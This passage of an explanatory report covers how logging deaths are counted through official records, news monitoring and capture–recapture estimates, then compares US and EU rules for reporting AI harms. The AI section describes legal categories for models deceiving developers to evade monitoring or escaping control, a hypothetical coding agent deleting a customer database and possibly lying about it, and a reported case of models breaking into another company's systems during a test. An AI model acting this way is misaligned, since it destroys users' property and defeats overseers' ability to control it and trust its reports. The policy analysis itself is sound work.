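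The investigators then visited the sawmill and recorded details that a death certificate would omit, such as the height of the load and the fact that no machine was holding the logs in place. They gave all seven deaths the same cause code, 916, for "struck by falling object". A logger killed by a falling tree could get this code too, so someone had to read the descriptions to see that these men had all died beside parked trucks.

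After logs rolling off trucks at sawmills killed three men within three weeks in the autumn of 1998, Struttmann and Scheerer went back through the programme's files. They found that such accidents had caused seven of the state's 45 logging-related deaths between 1994 and 1998. They recommended that sawmills either hold the load in place with a machine before anyone releases the chains, or protect the worker with a steel cage, which cost about $5,500.

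Even in this small set of carefully investigated deaths, the employment details are inconsistent. The article describes two of the men individually as self-employed loggers, but its summary lists five employees of small logging businesses, a sawmill's truck driver and one self-employed truck driver. Perhaps the two loggers owned companies that formally employed them. Employment status affects whether a death should have reached OSHA.

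Struttmann and Scheerer checked that the Kentucky list was complete by comparing it with CFOI. The comparison would have revealed clerical mistakes and any documents that only one programme had obtained. But the two programmes look for deaths in much the same way, so their agreement is weaker evidence that neither missed anyone.

### Alaska's count

Another system, the Alaska Occupational Injury Surveillance System, compiled information on work deaths from local, state and federal organisations and from news outlets. In *Work-related injuries in the Alaska logging industry, 1991-2014*, Springer, Lucas and colleagues used it to find 51 logging deaths over those 24 years. They also found 416 non-fatal injuries in a registry of patients treated at the state's acute-care hospitals.

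They first looked for records with the industry and occupation codes for logging. To catch any with the wrong code, they searched the descriptions in the remaining records for "forest", "log", "logging", "timber" and "tree". They then read every record they had found. They excluded arborists, who look after trees, and people cutting firewood on their own property.

This left 13 deaths of people doing logging-related work who could not be firmly placed in the logging industry. Springer and colleagues reported them separately as "logging-support" deaths, along with 53 non-fatal injuries. Including these deaths would raise the total by a quarter, from 51 to 64. The researchers left them out of the death rates because their employment figures covered only the logging industry. Reporting doubtful cases separately is sensible because it lets readers see how much the total depends on them.

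The hospital registry doesn't depend on employers to report injuries, but it includes only people who were admitted, kept for observation or transferred, or who died in the emergency department. It would not include a logger who went home after treatment for a broken finger, or one who was flown straight to a hospital outside Alaska.

Logging deaths fell from 44 in 1991–2004 to seven in 2005–14. The workforce also shrank, from 1,789 in 1991 to 278 in 2014, but the death rate began to rise around 2005. Springer and colleagues suggest that whatever made logging companies smaller might also have made the work more dangerous. The evidence is weak because, with so few workers, a single death in 2014 added about 360 per 100,000 to that year's rate. If two of the 13 doubtful deaths happened after 2004 and were logging deaths, the 2005–14 death rate would be more than a quarter higher.

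Surveillance can be useful even with such small numbers. Six helicopters crashed in 18 months while carrying logs or logging crews in Alaska, killing nine people. In 1993 NIOSH brought together industry and government representatives, who updated the safety recommendations. Only one such crash occurred in the next seven years. The recommendations may explain part of the drop, but companies were also cutting much less timber. The harvest from Alaska's national forests fell from 395 million board feet in 1992 to 120 million in 2000.

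### After the 2025 cuts

The state programmes depend heavily on NIOSH, which came close to losing most of its staff. On April 1, 2025, the federal health department sent layoff notices to 90% of NIOSH's roughly 1,000 employees, according to AIHA's *HHS Reverses NIOSH Staffing Cuts* (2026). The department reinstated 328 people in May but in June proposed a budget that would have cut the agency's funding by 80%, according to LHSFNA's *NIOSH Is Restored, Yet Uncertainty Clouds Agency’s Future*. In January 2026 the department withdrew all the layoff notices. By then, 233 people, about 22% of the staff, had left in the previous year, the trade magazine ISHN reported. Congress then gave NIOSH $366.8 million for the 2026 financial year, according to UCSF's *Victory! NIOSH Staff Reinstated!*.

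FACE survived the layoffs, though it had been shrinking for years before them. Struttmann and Scheerer reported programmes in 15 states in 2001, and Hammond and colleagues reported nine in 2012. NIOSH's list from August 2026 has eight, including Kentucky and Oregon. Oregon's programme has produced a free online course for new loggers, which Hurtado and colleagues described in February 2026.

The programmes' longer-term funding is less certain. NIOSH's *State Occupational Safety and Health Surveillance Program* lists 23 states funded to track work injuries and illnesses under an agreement that runs from 2021 to 2026. In August 2026 the page still listed the next round of funding as forecast. Sweetspot's *State Occupational Safety and Health Surveillance Program (U60)*, a listing on a commercial grants website, shows a new call for applications, with $40 million in total funding. It is unclear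 whether the states will have a gap in funding between the two agreements. Alaska is not among the 23, and it is unclear whether its surveillance system is still running.

The NIOSH layoffs did not directly affect CFOI, which belongs to the Department of Labor. In the 2025 financial year, the federal government put $2 million towards collecting CFOI's data, the states matched that sum, and the Bureau spent another $3 million on computers and other costs. The total was $7 million, or roughly $1,400 for each of the about 5,000 deaths in the census.

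## How many deaths does news monitoring add, and what does it miss?

CFOI's tables show how many news stories its staff used, but not how many deaths the staff would have missed without those stories. The best measurement of what news adds comes from oil and gas extraction, which, like logging, has remote worksites and many deaths on the road. NIOSH researchers recorded how they first learned of each of 470 deaths in that industry between 2014 and 2019, and they first learned of almost a third from the news. There does not seem to be a similar breakdown for logging.

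### Deaths in oil and gas

The researchers used Google Alerts, a service that emails subscribers when new web pages match their search terms. They also asked OSHA for its records from time to time, read industry newsletters, and heard about deaths from safety staff they knew. The table uses the totals from *Fatalities in Oil and Gas Extraction Database* and combines four kinds of OSHA record.

| How the researchers first learned of the death | Deaths | Share |
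| --- | --- | --- |
| OSHA records | 246 | 52.3% |
| Google Alerts | 116 | 24.7% |
| Other media | 33 | 7.0% |
| Safety staff the researchers knew | 36 | 7.7% |
| Other sources | 12 | 2.6% |
| No source recorded | 27 | 5.7% |

Google Alerts and other media were the first source for 149 deaths, or 32%, but the researchers might still have found some of these without the news. For example, if a local television station reports a death the next day and OSHA's record reaches the researchers three months later, the database will list Google Alerts as the source, even though the researchers would have learned of the death from OSHA anyway.

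The 149 deaths are therefore closer to an upper limit on how many the researchers could have learned of only from the news, because the news must have been the first source for any such death. The true number could exceed 149 only if some of the 27 deaths with no recorded source, or a few of those under "other sources", also came from news stories. In principle it could be as low as zero, because the published tables do not show how many of the 149 later appeared in OSHA's records. But zero is unlikely, because the database includes 97 deaths in road crashes, most of which employers do not have to report to OSHA, so the researchers probably depended on news and personal contacts for many of them.

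Even with all these sources, the database was far from complete. The researchers found 401 deaths from injuries, compared with 575 in CFOI. Their figure leaves out 69 deaths from heart problems, which CFOI does not normally count. Their total rose from 41% of CFOI's in 2016 to 86% in 2019. They probably missed more than the 174 deaths that separate the totals, because the two programmes had somewhat different rules and the researchers included 30 workers whose employers belonged to other industries.

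Some of the missing deaths were in road crashes. The researchers searched Texas crash records from 2017 to 2019 for adults who died in oil and gas counties in vehicles owned by the industry's companies. They found 56 workers who were not among the 470. The main database had 262 deaths nationwide in those years, so one state's crash records would have added 21%.

Local newspapers may well have covered many of these crashes. But half of the 56 workers were in pickup trucks, and a story about a pickup crash may not mention that the driver worked in the oil fields. A pickup carrying a logging crew is no easier to recognise than an oil worker's, although a log truck is.

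The researchers decided that searching crash records took too much work to continue. They stopped adding deaths to the database altogether after 2019, when their grant ended.

The 32% figure could be too low or too high for logging. Loggers are often self-employed, so OSHA hears about fewer of their deaths and news reports could add more. But journalists may pay less attention to logging deaths. Accidents that killed at least two people accounted for 17% of the deaths in the oil and gas database, and an explosion that kills several workers will get more coverage than a falling tree that kills one logger.

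### A news database that includes forestry

The nearest thing to a national news count for logging is AgInjuryNews, which the National Farm Medicine Center in Wisconsin launched in 2015. It grew out of an effort to collect stories about children injured on farms, and its staff soon added adults, forestry and fishing, according to *Redesigning a Sentinel Surveillance System*. They find cases through Google Alerts, sheriffs' Facebook pages, fundraising pages, tips from colleagues and a clipping service that searches for combinations of keywords.

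Weichelt and Gorucu (2018), in *Supplemental surveillance*, counted 681 people killed and 640 injured in the stories for 2015 and 2016, after removing 51 duplicates. The number of deaths counted rose from 285 in 2015 to 396 in 2016. Farms are unlikely to have become that much more dangerous in a year. Staff had only begun to search systematically in 2015, so they probably got better at finding stories. A news-based count can therefore rise because people are searching harder, even if the number of deaths hasn't changed.

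AgInjuryNews seems to include few logging deaths. Trees, logs or limbs were the main source of injury in only 14 of the 681 deaths. CFOI counted 91 logging deaths in 2016 alone, and trees or logs are normally involved in about three-quarters of logging deaths. Even if all 14 victims were loggers, the database would contain only a small share of the logging deaths in those two years. The staff's search terms may work better for farm accidents, since "tractor" or "barn" identifies a farm story more reliably than "tree" identifies a logging story.

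Nobody appears to have published a case-by-case comparison of AgInjuryNews with CFOI. *What about the Rest of Them?* (Weichelt, Scott and colleagues, 2021) instead used 13 incidents from AgInjuryNews to show where CFOI's rules leave deaths out. In eight, the people who died were not working. One was a 14-month-old girl in Wisconsin, struck by a wagon reversing in a barnyard. In another four, men between 60 and 74 died when vehicles hit the tractors they were driving on public roads, and it was unclear whether they were working. The remaining incident killed a tractor driver whom CFOI would count.

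The eight deaths of people who were not working are outside CFOI's scope, so they do not show that its staff failed to find anyone. The four tractor drivers are harder to classify. Some may have been moving equipment between fields, and CFOI should include any who were. Weichelt and colleagues want a separate count of everyone who dies from farm hazards, whether or not they were working. That count would be useful for preventing accidents, but it would not show how many work deaths CFOI misses.

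A comparison would also be difficult because CFOI staff now use AgInjuryNews. In 2016 the Bureau of Labor Statistics recommended it to state staff, and since 2019 the Bureau has used it to check how well states are finding deaths, according to AgInjuryNews' *Learn More*. If the Bureau sees a possible work death there, it can ask the state to follow it up, which should make CFOI more complete. But if a researcher now found every AgInjuryNews work death in CFOI, some might be there only because of AgInjuryNews.

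### Two lists of farm deaths in Pennsylvania

*Fatal agricultural injuries in Pennsylvania, 2015-2017* (Gorucu, Weichelt and Pate, 2019) combined AgInjuryNews with the state's own farm fatality dataset, whose compilers also used death certificates. Together the two lists had 104 deaths. The state dataset contained 73% of them (about 76) and AgInjuryNews 53% (about 55). Those counts add up to 131, so about 27 deaths were on both lists.

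AgInjuryNews therefore added about 28 deaths to the state's 76, an increase of 37%, even though it missed nearly half of the combined total. Some of the increase reflects differences in the programmes' rules, such as how long after an accident a death could still count. AgInjuryNews had a higher proportion of road deaths and of women, while the state list had a higher proportion of people from Anabaptist communities, such as the Amish.

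New York's count of farm deaths mixes news reports with other lists. The New York Center for Agricultural Medicine and Health pays a clipping service to find stories about the deaths, and its staff cross-check them with AgInjuryNews and the state's CFOI programme. In *Agricultural Fatalities in New York State from 2009-2018*, Scott and Dalton (2020) counted 169 deaths over the ten years, including six in which a tree was the main source of injury. They acknowledge that some deaths may not have been reported as work-related in newspapers or to the authorities.

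News counts are available sooner than official ones. The Northeast Center for Occupational Health and Safety (2023) identified 37 farm deaths in its region for 2022, using AgInjuryNews as a cross-check, before the state CFOI programmes had released their figures. It warned that its count might be incomplete because those figures were not yet available.

The method also misses deaths that no news outlet covers. According to Penn State Extension's *2025 Pennsylvania Farm Fatal Injury Summary* (2026), its list of 19 known deaths may be incomplete because there are fewer newspapers in rural areas. McLaughlin (2026), in *Off-road vehicles, heavy equipment remain leading cause of death*, reports that the lead researcher, Florence Becot, added one death after someone emailed her about it. If newspapers keep closing in timber counties, a news count of logging deaths could fall even if just as many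 loggers die.

Uneven coverage can also distort comparisons between places. *Heat-Related Illnesses Among U.S. Agricultural Workers from 2016 to 2024*, which uses AgInjuryNews, warns that media coverage could influence which regions and months appear to have the most cases. It advises readers to treat its findings as a description of the incidents the media reported.

### Why news finds deaths more easily than injuries

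The Tree Care Industry Association (TCIA) represents companies that prune and remove trees, usually around homes, roads and power lines. It reviewed 158 accidents in 2013, 79 of them fatal, according to Green Industry Pros' *Tree Care Accident Numbers on the Rise*. The article describes these as accidents reported by the media, but TCIA also used OSHA investigations and reports from colleagues in the industry.

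In Alaska's logging records, by contrast, 89% of injuries were non-fatal. If tree care had the same ratio, 79 deaths would have come with about 640 non-fatal injuries, but TCIA found only 79 non-fatal ones. The real shortfall could be much larger or smaller, because loggers and tree trimmers do different work and their accidents may not be equally likely to kill. Alaska's non-fatal cases also came from a hospital registry that left out most minor injuries, while TCIA could include any accident it heard about. Still, it is hard to believe that half of all tree care accidents are fatal.

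TCIA's count of non-fatal accidents rose from 44 in 2012 to 79 in 2013, and a TCIA adviser concluded that serious accidents seemed to be increasing. They may have been, but journalists could also have covered more injuries, or TCIA could have found more of the stories. Deaths are a better guide to the trend because a search is less likely to miss them, and they fell slightly, from 84 to 79.

News stories can also lack detail. Trees or limbs struck and killed 25 of the people in the 2013 count, and TCIA lacked the information to analyse any of these deaths further. In its more recent list of accidents, TCIA often could not tell whether the victim was at work. When a man died after falling from a tree in Harris County, Texas, in July 2025, the local television report did not make clear whether he was a worker or a resident.

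The non-fatal cases on this list suggest what attracts reporters. Many describe firefighters rescuing someone from a broken lift or a tree, and some of those rescued were unhurt. A worker stuck 75 feet in the air makes a good story even if he comes down safely, but a reporter will probably never hear of a logger who breaks his leg and whom a workmate drives to hospital.

AgInjuryNews shows a similar pattern. Among people in its 2015 and 2016 stories whose outcome was known, 59% of those hurt at worksites died, compared with 35% of those hurt on public roads. Farm machinery may be deadlier than road crashes, but reporters can also learn about crashes from the police and passing drivers. Logging accidents usually happen out of sight, so news stories are likely to miss an especially large share of loggers' nonfatal injuries.

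*Tractors, Trees, and Rollover Protective Structures* (Sorensen, Milkovich and colleagues, 2024) compared several sources on accidents in which a tree or branch hits a tractor driver. AgInjuryNews had 17 deaths and eight non-fatal injuries between January 2016 and July 2023. Using a national sample of hospitals, the researchers estimated that emergency departments treated 3,851 such injuries between 2010 and 2022. That is about 300 a year, compared with about one non-fatal injury a year in the news.

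Most of the injuries were not severe. Emergency departments sent 77% of the patients home, and hospitals admitted 17%, which is still about 50 people a year. The hospital figures are not restricted to people at work, so some of these drivers were probably clearing their own land, and the researchers could not check which patients also appeared in AgInjuryNews. Neither problem is big enough to explain the gap. News monitoring was nearly useless for measuring this kind of injury, although it found 17 deaths.

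The same researchers surveyed farmers who had fitted protective rollbars to their tractors and found 22 close calls involving trees or other falling objects. One farmer was dragging out firewood when a dead cedar fell on the rollbar instead of on him. Nobody would have written a news story or a hospital record about that, so the researchers could learn of it only by asking him.

### Ambulance and hospital records

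Researchers need medical records to count non-fatal injuries. *Agricultural youth injuries* cites an estimate that traditional surveillance may miss as many as 88% of non-fatal farm injuries. The main official source on non-fatal injuries, a survey of employers, leaves out farms with fewer than 11 employees. The survey does cover logging companies, but *Using hospitalization data for injury surveillance in agriculture, forestry and fishing* cites research showing that it underestimates their injuries too. This supports the suspicion that loggers' official injury rate is low partly because some injuries go unreported.

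Scott and colleagues have used ambulance crews' reports to look for non-fatal logging injuries. Crews write up calls for medical reasons, whether the patient is an employee, a contractor or self-employed. A report that a log rolled onto a man's leg in the woods can therefore reveal an injury that is missing from both the newspapers and the employers' survey.

Reading these reports by hand is slow because few ambulance calls involve loggers or farm workers. *The development of a machine learning algorithm to identify occupational injuries* describes an attempt to automate the search for farm injuries with software that learns to recognise the relevant reports. It argues that this is particularly useful in the Northeast, where most farms are exempt from OSHA's rules.

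Ambulance reports will still miss loggers for whom nobody calls an ambulance. On a remote site, it may be quicker for a workmate to drive the injured man to hospital. The ambulance crew may also record what hit the patient but not his job, so researchers again have to decide whether he was working. Researchers also need permission to use these confidential medical records, whereas news reports are public.

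### Estimating the deaths on neither list

Even a combined list leaves out the deaths that no source found, and capture–recapture is a way to estimate how many there were. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and see what share of it is marked. If a fifth of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about a fifth of the fish in the lake.

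Suppose an official list has 60 logging deaths, a news list has 50, and 40 deaths are on both. Together the lists contain 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 different deaths. The official list includes 40 of the 50 deaths in the news, or 80%. If it also includes 80% of all deaths, then its 60 deaths are 80% of the total, and the total is 60 ÷ 0.8 = 75. The general formula is:

estimated total = (deaths on list A × deaths on list B) ÷ deaths on both

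With these numbers, the estimate is 60 × 50 ÷ 40 = 75, so about five deaths are on neither list. Chance alone makes this estimate uncertain. If there really were 75 deaths, two independent lists of these sizes would typically share 38 to 42 of them, giving estimates between 71 and 79.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a death on one list is no more or less likely to be on the other. This is often false. A reporter may learn about a death from an OSHA press release, or an OSHA inspector may open an investigation after reading the newspaper. Suppose 75 people died and the lists still contain 60 and 50 deaths, but because of these tips they share 48. The estimate falls to 60 × 50 ÷ 48 = 62.5. Together the lists contain 62 different deaths, so a researcher would conclude that almost none are missing, when 13 are.

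Missed matches, by contrast, raise the estimate. If staff fail to match four of the original 40 pairs, the overlap falls to 36 and the estimate rises to 83.

| What happens when 75 people die | Deaths on both lists | Deaths apparently found | Estimated total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The lists are independent | 40 | 70 | 75 |
| Reporters and officials tip each other off | 48 | 62 | 62.5 |
| Staff fail to match four deaths | 36 | 74 | 83.3 |

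Estimates can be too low even if reporters and officials never speak to each other, because some deaths are easier for everyone to find. Suppose 50 of the 75 loggers died working on crews and 25 died working alone. The official list has 40 of the crew deaths, the news list has 30, and 24 are on both. Each list has five of the deaths among men working alone, and one is on both. In total, the official list has 45 deaths, the news list has 35, and 25 are on both. The formula gives 45 × 35 ÷ 25 = 63, which is 12 too few.

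A researcher who knew which men worked alone could solve this by making separate estimates. The estimate would be 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50 for the crews and 5 × 5 ÷ 1 = 25 for the men working alone, which add up to the correct total of 75. But the second estimate would be very unreliable because it depends on a single match. If the lists had shared two of those deaths instead of one, it would have been 12.5. The records also may not show who was working alone. For the oil and gas database, researchers specifically looked for this information and still could not establish it for 15% of deaths.

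The Pennsylvania lists show how much these assumptions matter. The formula gives 76 × 55 ÷ 27, or about 155 farm deaths, which would mean that 51 were missing from both lists. But Gorucu and colleagues found that the two programmes had different rules, and a death that the state's rules excluded could not appear on both lists. If, say, 15 of the deaths found only in AgInjuryNews were outside the state's rules, removing them would reduce the estimate to about 113 and the number missing from both lists to 24.

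The estimate could also be too low, because Pennsylvania's programme used news reports too. Deaths that made the newspapers were more likely to be on both lists, and deaths that got no coverage were less likely to be on either. The published totals don't show which error is larger. The 28 deaths that AgInjuryNews added are much firmer evidence of what news monitoring can contribute than any estimate of what both lists missed.

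For logging, a researcher could compare OSHA's records with a news search done without consulting them. CFOI would be a poor choice for either list because its staff already use both sources. The two lists would have to cover the same places, dates and kinds of work, and the researcher would need to estimate deaths among employees and the self-employed separately where the numbers allowed. Even then, the formula could not account for deaths that had no chance of appearing on either list, and it would also miss AI harms that only the developer can see.

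## Which AI harms must be reported to a government?

An American employer must report most deaths at work to OSHA, whatever the cause. But whether an AI company must report a death that its system contributed to depends on the kind of system, the place and, under some laws, how many other people the same incident hurt.

The table lists the main rules. In December 2026, only California's law, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and the federal order on automated vehicles have much practical effect.

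| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Who receives the report | Start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of "frontier" models | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of "frontier" models | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers of "frontier" models | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | January 1, 2027 |
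| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | "Without undue delay" (2 to 15 days under a voluntary code) | European Commission's AI Office | August 2, 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of "high-risk" systems | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authorities | Postponed to December 2027 or later |
| Federal crash order | Makers and operators of automated vehicles | 5 days for serious crashes | Federal road safety regulator | 2021, amended June 2025 |

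### The three state laws

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* all apply to companies that train frontier models. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later rounds of training. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor signed that state's act, SB 315, in July, and most of it takes effect in January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

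California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report any "critical safety incident", which their laws define identically. California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" the incident, so a company that is still investigating whether an event qualifies could argue that it has not discovered one yet. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

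A developer's report to California can be very short. The state asks for the date, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Members of the public can also report incidents, through a portal that the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) describes in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Cal OES has to review what developers send, but it only "may" review what the public sends, so it would have no duty to look at a report from a dead user's family.

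A large developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, can face a civil penalty for failing to report of up to $1 million in California, and up to $3 million for a repeat violation in New York. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but neither law sets a penalty for them.

Congress could still override these laws. A bipartisan draft bill would have done so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

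### Four kinds of critical safety incident

An event is a critical safety incident if it fits any of these descriptions:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" turns into actual harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
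- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The first three apply only after harm has occurred. If thieves copy a model's weights but have not yet hurt anyone with them, the developer does not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The 51 logging deaths in 2024 would have passed the 50-person threshold only if they had all happened in one incident.

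The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evaded the control of its developer or user; or, with no meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or done something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

Deception is the only category that can cover an event before anyone is hurt. It counts only if the model deceives its developer, not just a customer, and does so outside a test designed to provoke deception. The deception must also show that a catastrophe has become materially more likely, and the laws do not explain how to judge that. Usually only the developer could notice such behaviour, and the developer also decides whether it meets all the conditions.

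The California Legislature's findings describe incident reports as a way to inform authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks". But for three of the four categories, authorities will hear about a risk only after it has killed or injured people or destroyed a great deal of property.

### The European rules and the news

The EU's AI Act requires "serious incidents" to be reported. These are incidents in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to even one death, serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues point out that near misses do not count.

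Article 55 applies this definition to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models have had to track and report serious incidents since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce the rule since August 2026.

Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps to decide who gets a public benefit. Their providers will have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report any other serious incident. These reports were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed its main high-risk duties to December 2027, and to a later date for AI in some regulated products. Article 73 can therefore have little effect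 before those dates.

Article 55 does not explain how a developer should find out about incidents, but the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, signatories must monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases. They must also give users, other businesses and third parties a clear way to report incidents to them. They must report a serious incident within two to 15 days of finding it, depending on its severity. They then send updates every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

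The code therefore makes news monitoring part of a formal reporting system. Developers need outside information because their software cannot detect every harm. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of faults in cloud services for generative AI, in which people reported 38.3% of the faults and automated monitors found the rest. Harm that occurs outside the system should be even harder to detect automatically. If a chatbot user dies, for example, the developer may see only that the conversations stopped.

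But the code relies on developers to look for evidence against themselves. A CFOI employee who reads about a logger's death has nothing to lose by counting it, but a developer that reads about a death linked to its chatbot has to decide whether the chatbot contributed, and concluding that it did could help the family's lawyers. The monitoring duty may be most useful afterwards, because a signatory will find it hard to claim it didn't know about a case that was in the newspapers.

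Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice in 2025, although Article 55 of the AI Act still applies to it. Late that year, the Future of Life Institute found no framework published by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI for reporting serious incidents. OpenAI told the institute that it had formal plans for responding to incidents, so a company without a published framework may still have a procedure. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents.

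### A chatbot, a robotaxi and a coding agent

The rules treat some harms very differently from others, as three invented cases show. In the first, a man kills himself after months of conversation with a chatbot. In the second, a driverless taxi hits a cyclist, who goes to hospital with a broken wrist. In the third, a company gives a coding agent access to its systems, and the agent deletes the company's customer database.

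| Rule | Chatbot death | Robotaxi collision | Deleted database |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State frontier-model laws | Probably not reportable | Not reportable | Almost certainly not reportable |
| EU, Article 55 | Reportable if the model has systemic risk and contributed to the death | Probably not reportable | Possibly reportable if the harm is serious |
| EU, Article 73 (once it applies) | Usually not reportable | Not reportable | Usually not reportable |
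| Federal crash order | Not reportable | Reportable within five days | Not reportable |

The chatbot case involves one death, which is far below the state laws' threshold for a catastrophe. Nobody has stolen the model's weights, and the chatbot has not deceived its developer. The remaining category is loss of control, which the laws do not define. A lawyer could argue that a chatbot is out of control if it encourages suicide against its developer's rules, but "loss of control" more naturally describes a model that people cannot stop or correct.

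In the EU, the developer would have to report the death if its model had systemic risk and led to the death, even indirectly. The model's role is difficult to judge, because the man may have been ill for years and the developer could conclude that the conversations made no difference. Article 73 would not normally apply, because an ordinary chatbot is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

The company that runs a chatbot may not have built the model. If a small firm built a companion app on another company's frontier model, the state laws don't require the small firm to report. Yet it may be the only company that knows who the user was or has heard from his family.

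The **robotaxi** is the most straightforward case. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has required makers and operators of automated vehicles to report crashes since 2021. Under the version of its order that took effect in June 2025, a company has five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or the vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected person. Less serious crashes of driverless vehicles go into a monthly report if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

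The company has to report the crash whether or not its software was at fault. The order applies if the automated system was on in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company must still report if the system handed control to a human just before the crash. The order also counts a media report as notice of a crash. NHTSA publishes much of the data with the companies' names, so outsiders can compare individual crashes with news coverage.

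The state laws do not apply to software that only drives cars, because it is not a general-purpose model. In Europe, cars come under vehicle-safety rules instead of Article 73. The federal order also leaves out near misses. The Waymo taxi on the tracks in Phoenix hit nothing, so the company probably did not have to report the incident as a crash.

A milder version of the coding agent case has already happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites an agent with remote access to a user's computer that made unintended changes and left the machine unusable. The source is the user's own online post.

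The state laws count intangible property, so lost data could qualify as damage, but only if the loss exceeded $1 billion, excluding any fall in the company's share price. Even a loss that large might not be reportable. An accidental deletion is not obviously a cyberattack or a theft, so the developer would have to decide whether the agent had evaded its user's control. If the agent lied to the company about what it had done, the lie itself would not make the incident reportable, because the deception category covers only lies to the developer.

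Under Article 55, the deletion might be "serious harm to property", if data counts as property. If the company ran a power grid, the deletion might be a disruption of critical infrastructure, but only if the disruption was irreversible. A company with good backups could lose a week's work without anyone having to report it.

If the database held personal data, European privacy law could require the company that lost the data to notify a data protection regulator within 72 hours. The report might not name the model behind the agent, so someone counting AI incidents could easily miss it.

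### How low should the threshold be?

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during an internal test its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It was doubtful whether any of the three state laws would have required a report, which gave critics of the laws a prominent example. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the thresholds are too high. If developers have to report only mass deaths or enormous damage, governments will learn little they would not have known anyway.

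This objection is especially strong when mandatory reporting is compared with news monitoring. An AI incident that killed 51 people would be widely reported, so the mandatory report might add details but would rarely reveal an incident that journalists had missed. News monitoring could also find many smaller harms that the state laws leave out, such as the chatbot death.

Arnold and Llerena also think the deception category requires too much of a first report. A developer may be unable to tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether the event points to a greater danger, until someone has investigated, and the report is supposed to give officials the information to start investigating. Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report stolen models and loss of control even when nobody is hurt, but would give them more time to report less urgent events.

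The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, makes the industry's case for narrower rules in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It argues that an overly broad definition of what must be reported would produce so many reports that officials could overlook the serious ones, and that a vague definition would lead companies to report different things. It also warns that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to have already found the cause.

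The Forum prefers voluntary sharing for near misses and early warning signs. Its members agreed in March 2025 to tell one another about certain vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum fears that companies would share less information if sharing it could trigger a legal duty to report.

Whether there would be too many reports to handle depends on what the rule covers. CFOI staff already review tens of thousands of documents a year, so a well-staffed office could probably handle a few thousand AI reports, but it could not handle a report of every harmful conversation on a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use.

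The Forum is right that companies need a precise definition, but a precise definition can still have a low threshold. Under the federal crash order, for example, a company can easily establish whether someone went to hospital. By contrast, the deception category in the state laws covers very few events and is still hard to apply. Voluntary sharing among developers may prevent accidents, but outside researchers can't use it to count incidents.

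In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called its failure to cover the OpenAI breach a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The next week, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans (CalMatters, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). In New York, the office that receives the reports will be able to consider extra reporting requirements through its rulemaking power, so the state may not need a new law to require more.

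### How many reports have governments received?

Outsiders can count the crashes in NHTSA's data, but California has published no count of critical safety incidents. Its reporting portal's web page gives no figure. The state's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official list of the summaries that the Office of Emergency Services must produce, showed none filed as of August 2026. The first is due on January 1, 2027. The European Commission does not seem to have published a count of reports under Article 55 either. The number of serious AI incidents formally reported is therefore unknown and could be zero.

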